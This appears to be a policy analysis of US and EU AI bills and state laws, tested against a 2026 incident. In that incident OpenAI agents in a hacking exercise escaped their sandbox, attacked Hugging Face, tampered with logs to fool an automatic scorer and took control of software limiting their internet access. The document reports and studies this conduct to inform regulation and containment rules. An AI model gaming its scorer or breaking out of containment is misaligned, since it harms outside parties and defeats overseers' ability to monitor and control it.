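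The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the three levels of duty the bill sets. Each level also includes the duties of the level above it in the table.

| Developer | Who counts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has begun training a model that takes more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each model by the time of its release; report serious safety incidents |
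| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan; pay for a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a government-licensed verifier, who can see unredacted records at any time |

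These duties mostly create safety work. The verifiers would have much better access than METR had at OpenAI. They would judge whether, given a developer's precautions, the expected benefits of its models outweigh the catastrophic risk, which is harder than judging whether the developer followed its own plan. The developer would also pay them, so the bill requires a yearly report to Congress on whether they remain independent of the industry.

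The bill's strongest restriction is an emergency power that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people, or destroys at least $1 billion of property. The model must contribute to the incident by helping with a weapon, acting without real human oversight or escaping control. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and officials would need new findings to renew it. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. A verifier who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it.

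Commerce could therefore act before an incident, which Lieu's bill doesn't allow. It's less clear that this power would have covered the Hugging Face incident. The agents took a limited amount of private data, so officials would have needed to argue that the same model might soon do something far worse. Perhaps they could have, given how many agents took part. An order against internal use could also stop the developer's safety researchers from using the model, unless officials wrote it more narrowly.

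The bill would make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, that clause would conflict with the shutdown power that Lieu wants to give Homeland Security. The clause might not prevent another order like June's, since Commerce could again cite foreign intelligence services rather than catastrophic risk.

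The sponsors' hardest dispute has been over state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding their own requirements for catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, and its summary lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. When the earlier draft appeared, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that it replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. On November 19, Trahan published a revised summary that would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal bill would and override weaker ones. At the end of November, she had not released matching bill text, and the original bill was still in committee.

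### Newer bills, a hearing and lawsuits

The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act followed in early December. The MONITOR Act would restrict release. The SAFE AI Act would routinely restrict internal use through government tests, while the FRONTIER Act would restrict it only in an emergency. The SAFE AI Act therefore comes closest to addressing what happened at OpenAI, but it is also the least advanced of these proposals because its sponsors have published it only for discussion.

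Lieu is writing another bill, on testing and disclosure, and plans to publish it before the end of the year. He said on December 1 that Congress should set broad standards and let agencies set the details, because specific requirements would go out of date (Saxena, 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*). This might avoid obsolete rules like those in 1a3orn's story about facial tattoos, but it would leave testers unsure what the law means for them until an agency writes its rules.

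METR and others testified at the Senate hearing on September 30, but the hearing led to no restrictions. Hearings can matter without a vote, since they helped the FDA's critics change how the agency behaved. But a single hearing is weak evidence that the Senate will act.

Two lawsuits against OpenAI could have an effect sooner, one from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and one from California. California filed its suit on November 16 and alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The effect on safety work would depend on what a court objected to. If it blamed OpenAI for leaving its monitoring software off, other developers would have a strong reason to switch theirs on. If it treated the hacking exercise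 itself as reckless, they might run fewer exercises.

### Laws that were already on the way

The United States had little federal law on advanced AI before the summer, though states had done more. In mid-June, a selective tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed one enacted federal AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which concerns intimate images published without consent.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It makes large developers publish safety plans, protects whistleblowers and requires incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

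Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits don't begin until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The legislature passed the bill before the Hugging Face attack in July, so its passage was not a response to the attack, although the governor signed it that month. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the passed bill with the first Obernolte and Trahan draft in June.

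Two state laws take effect within six months of the attack, so someone looking back in a few years could easily conclude that the attack caused them. The laws mainly require developers to disclose information and, in Illinois, to pay for audits. They don't forbid anyone to train a powerful model or stop researchers from testing one.

### Reactions in Europe

In Europe the export order caused more political alarm than the jailbreak behind it. European lawmakers called America's power to switch off a model a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. Britain had already set up a £500 million fund for home-grown AI developers, and the order gave the fund's supporters a new argument. So far there is more talk than evidence of new spending, but if governments do act, an American restriction on dangerous capability could lead other countries to develop more of that capability. 1a3orn and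 Belrose predicted a version of this, except that here allied governments would do the building.

### Pauses without a law

Companies and testers restricted themselves more than governments restricted them. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack without a government order, and no federal law clearly gave officials the power to issue one.

The other voluntary pauses, by AISI and Anthropic, were pauses in testing. They followed real containment failures, but they halted more safety testing than any new law did in 2026. Another developer or institute could do the same after the next accident, even if Congress passes a bill that protects testing.

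## Can exemptions protect safety work without leaving gaps?

To protect testing, the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't count anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" as an incident. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. If the exemption covers that attack, the Act would have done nothing about the event its sponsors cited when they announced the bill.

### The Kill Switch Act and the Hugging Face breach

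Several technology sites concluded that the exemption does cover the attack. Tom's Hardware wrote in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* that an identical event wouldn't appear to trigger the bill's emergency powers. TechRepublic was more cautious in *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*, writing that such an event might not trigger them. HotHardware wrote in *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* that the bill wouldn't cover any of the episode.

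The table applies the draft from the US House of Representatives to the breach. The system, the company and the setting must all qualify, and at least one of the four kinds of conduct must have occurred.

| Requirement | Facts of the breach | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| System: more than $100 million of computing power | The internal model was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol | Probably |
| Company: offers "such technology" to others and earned $500 million from it last year | OpenAI never offered the internal model, and launched GPT-5.6 Sol only in June 2026 | Unclear |
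| Conduct: sabotaging a shutdown instruction | OpenAI's account describes none | No |
| Conduct: causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage | No deaths and limited financial harm | No |
| Conduct: hiding something from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Agents tried to tamper with logs | Arguably |
| Conduct: pursuing an unintended goal | Agents broke into other companies' systems to cheat | Probably |
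| Setting: outside red-teaming or other structured testing | The attack began in a test and spread beyond it | Disputed |

The bill defines a covered system only by what its computing power cost. If OpenAI met the company requirement through an older product with enough revenue, Homeland Security could arguably order it to shut down any other system whose computing power cost enough, including an unreleased one. The obvious reading of the company requirement, though, leaves out a model that its developer never sells, and OpenAI's lawyers would presumably argue that the bill is about products.

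The last two kinds of conduct are also open to dispute. METR found that the attempts to tamper with logs were part of an effort to fool the automatic scorer, and a scorer may not be a "monitoring mechanism". OpenAI could also argue that the agents were pursuing the goal it had set, solving the exercise, and had only chosen the wrong means. That defence seems weak because the bill's examples of an unintended goal include a system that changes its safety restrictions without permission, and the agents had taken control of software meant to limit their internet access. OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the group.

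### Inside or outside the test?

The result therefore depends mostly on the exemption for tests. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real-world conditions and uses an adversarial method to find an AI system's flaws. It doesn't define "other structured testing".

The argument for exempting the breach relies on the ordinary meaning of "other structured testing." OpenAI was running a fixed set of exercises with an automatic scorer, which would normally count as structured testing. The definition also treats red-teaming as one kind of structured testing, so "other" structured testing must lack at least one of red-teaming's three features. The bill does not rule out the controlled environment as the missing feature. On this reading, the breach is exempt even though the agents got out.

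The case against applying the exemption is that the agents had left the test by the time they did the damage. If a car breaks through the fence of a closed track and hits someone on a public road, most people would say the crash happened outside the track, even if the driver was still trying to set a lap time. Courts also often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific term before it, so "other structured testing" might require a controlled environment too. OpenAI described its environment as "highly isolated", but the agents spent days on other companies' servers. It would also be strange to read the bill as excluding its sponsors' own example.

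It's hard to predict what a court would decide, because the first reading fits the wording slightly better but the second fits the purpose much better. HotHardware's description of the episode as contained within an evaluation is wrong, because the containment failed.

The ambiguity would matter long before a case reached court. A company has 15 days to report an incident, and its own lawyers would first decide whether one had happened. If they chose the reading that exempts tests, Homeland Security might never learn of the event. The department couldn't fix the wording, because the bill directs it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems but not the definition of an incident.

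The bill might have applied earlier, because the agents' behaviour began during training, which isn't testing in the ordinary sense. Agents first reached the internet without permission on May 26, and a team at OpenAI noticed this kind of activity in late May. If the team's knowledge counted as the company becoming aware of an incident, OpenAI's report would have been due by about mid-June, nearly a month before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that the leaders responsible for security didn't yet understand what the team had seen.

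Congress could remove most of the doubt by ending the exemption when an AI system affects a person who hasn't agreed to the test, or a computer whose owner hasn't. Testers could still provoke any behaviour they liked inside a simulation. The change would also cover conduct like that in AISI's July test, where the agents didn't need to escape. It would miss the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own network unless the exemption also ended when an AI system affected computers not included in the written test plan.

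### The FRONTIER Act and the state laws

The FRONTIER Act exempts much less. The bill text on Lori Trahan's website lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" and mentions tests in only one. Under that one, a developer has to report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exception is deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior", so a team testing for deception doesn't have to report every instance. OpenAI had used ExploitGym to measure hacking, so deception during that test wouldn't be exempt.

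Under the bill, loss of control is a separate kind of incident, with no exemption for tests and no minimum amount of harm. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post whose author isn't a lawyer, interprets this as covering any model that breaks out of its test sandbox. The bill applies to unreleased models, so on that reading OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report once it had good reason to believe a model had broken out.

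But the bill doesn't define loss of control. A company could claim that it never lost control because it could have switched the agents off at any time. The missing definition could also penalize careful testers. Suppose a developer puts one sandbox inside another and asks a model to escape from the inner one. If the model succeeds, the test has worked and nobody outside is in danger, but the developer may still have to report it or risk a fine of up to $1 million a day. It might run fewer such tests as a result. An exemption for planned escapes that stay inside the outer sandbox would solve this.

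The bill also protects outside testing by not treating a model as released when a developer shares it mainly for evaluation. A developer can therefore give METR a model before publishing the required safety report. But the developer could also give the model to hundreds of business customers and call them evaluators. To catch this, the Commerce Department would have to find out what those customers were using it for.

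State laws are narrower. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the definition of an incident that California, New York and Illinois share and found it unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report the breach. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena doubted that anyone could easily prove all of this from what was public in July.

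The case became stronger in August, when METR's finding about the logs provided evidence of deception and OpenAI conceded that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. But Arnold and Llerena's main objection still holds. A law shouldn't require a report only after someone has established that a model was being deceptive, because a regulator usually needs the report to find that out.

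### Exempting users or purposes

The Kill Switch Act's other exemption, for personal, academic or non-commercial use, does little now because hardly any university earns $500 million from an AI system. It would matter if Homeland Security later lowered that threshold, since the department couldn't remove the exemption.

A company might try to use this exemption by moving an unreleased model into a research subsidiary that sells nothing. The bill counts affiliates' revenue toward its size threshold, but the exemption refers only to the entity that runs the system. Homeland Security could argue that research for a parent company's products is commercial, but it would first have to learn that the subsidiary existed, because exempt entities don't have to report. The exemption also has little to do with how dangerous a model is, since a model that can break into a hospital's computers can do so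 even when a university runs it.

Article 2(6) of the European Union's AI Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Together, these exemptions protect most laboratory work, including commercial work, and nobody has to apply for them.

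These exemptions would probably also cover the test behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI never meant to market the internal model, and their exception for real-world testing seems to be about planned trials, so it probably wouldn't cover an accidental escape. Other EU law, including the law against hacking, would still apply.

A developer could exploit Article 2(8) by keeping a model in "testing" for months while its staff used it for ordinary work. The act limits this somewhat, because using a system for one's own purposes in the EU can count as putting it into service. But that limit covers only use in the EU, and a company doing exempt work doesn't have to tell regulators about it, so they would probably need a whistleblower to learn of it.

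### Safe harbours for outside testers

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue good-faith testers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical one). Independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies, to stop companies from favouring friendly researchers.

Longpre and another group of colleagues extended this in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They proposed that testers report flaws in a standard form, that companies run disclosure programmes with legal protection, and that a shared system pass reports to every developer with the same flaw. The CERT centre did something similar for software after the Morris worm. These proposals would also give a tester who finds a jailbreak like the one in Fable 5 a clearer way to report it.

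These promises bind only the company that makes them. If a tester's agent attacks an outsider, as happened at AISI, the outsider can still sue and prosecutors can still bring charges. Congress could protect good-faith testing by law, but a loosely written law would let OpenAI claim protection for its own hacking exercises. A safer law would protect only people with no financial interest in the model, and withdraw that protection if they knowingly put outsiders at risk. Courts would then judge whether testers acted in good faith, which is slow but better than leaving that judgment to the company being tested.

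The FRONTIER Act would give very strong protection to a small group, licensed verifiers. People harmed by a catastrophe couldn't sue a verifier that had assessed the model unless the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This might persuade firms to take on the work. But a careless verifier would face little risk of being sued by victims, so the main check would be the Commerce Department's power to revoke its licence. The clause wouldn't protect unlicensed academics.

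### Confidential reports

Aviation's reporting system worked because pilots trusted NASA and faced less punishment if they reported. Both federal bills offer similar confidentiality but very little leniency. The Kill Switch Act would exempt reports from freedom-of-information requests and let Homeland Security consider voluntary disclosure when it sets a fine. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public, as well as developers, file confidential reports, so an outside tester could report an accident that the developer had called a routine test.

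Leniency would encourage reporting, but a company could try to get leniency for a reckless test by reporting it after it had caused damage. The aviation system denies protection for recklessness and accidents, and an AI version could do the same. Companies might also skip difficult tests to avoid finding anything they would have to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies don't benefit from staying ignorant of risks, and letting companies combine some findings in anonymous reports.

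Someone also has to check whether the reports are accurate. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst ones, preferably with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could also ask to receive the reports, which would make them harder for one federal office to ignore.

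Confidentiality also shouldn't prevent victims from learning who attacked them. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but didn't learn whose agent it was until days later. Neither bill's reporting rules require developers to notify a company that their agents have attacked it. That duty would be easy to add and wouldn't make testing harder.

### Rules for containing tests

Containment rules let testers keep studying dangerous behaviour but require them to protect everyone else. Both developers and outside testers need such rules. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, an outside firm that tests its models, had accidentally left a hacking exercise connected to the public internet.

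A rule that merely required a sandbox would have achieved little in July. OpenAI had tested and approved its sandbox, but the agents found unknown flaws in the software that let them install packages. OpenAI's new precautions suggest what a better rule might require:

- One broken component should not be enough to let a model reach the internet.
- Software should monitor the model's written reasoning whenever a strong model uses tools in training or tests.
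- Staff who receive the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI chose these precautions for itself and could relax them under commercial pressure. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that government agencies define hazard levels for AI, with matching safeguards, as they do for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle pathogens. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. Under such a scheme, testers could take ordinary precautions when switching off a weak model's filters, but would need a much more secure facility to switch off a strong model's.

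A company might evade these rules by rating its own model too low or describing a poorly isolated network as controlled. An examiner could check the isolation by trying to break out of the sandbox before the test begins. Cost is a more serious problem for small testers, who may not be able to afford a secure facility. A government could let approved researchers use a shared one, which would cost public money but keep containment rules from effectively banning independent testing.

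### Use behind closed doors

Developers also use unreleased models for everyday work, so exempting everything that happens before release would leave much of the danger unregulated. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses behind closed doors as well as public releases (Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*). IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* likewise recommends rules for internal use. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say companies have often not deployed safeguards internally (reported by Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*).

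Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposes a much stricter rule, under which companies could use only publicly released models for their own research and development. This would make the strongest models visible to outsiders sooner. But it would also reward a company for releasing a model early, even if it wasn't ready. Developers would still need to test models before release, so they would have a strong reason to describe other internal work as testing.

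The FRONTIER Act would instead make large developers send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Its emergency orders could also apply to particular people or purposes, so Commerce could stop a company from using a dangerous model to write product code while letting its safety researchers study the model on isolated machines. The company might then relabel some product work as safety research. For the largest developers, a licensed verifier could check for this in the model's unredacted records, which would show what staff had asked it to do.
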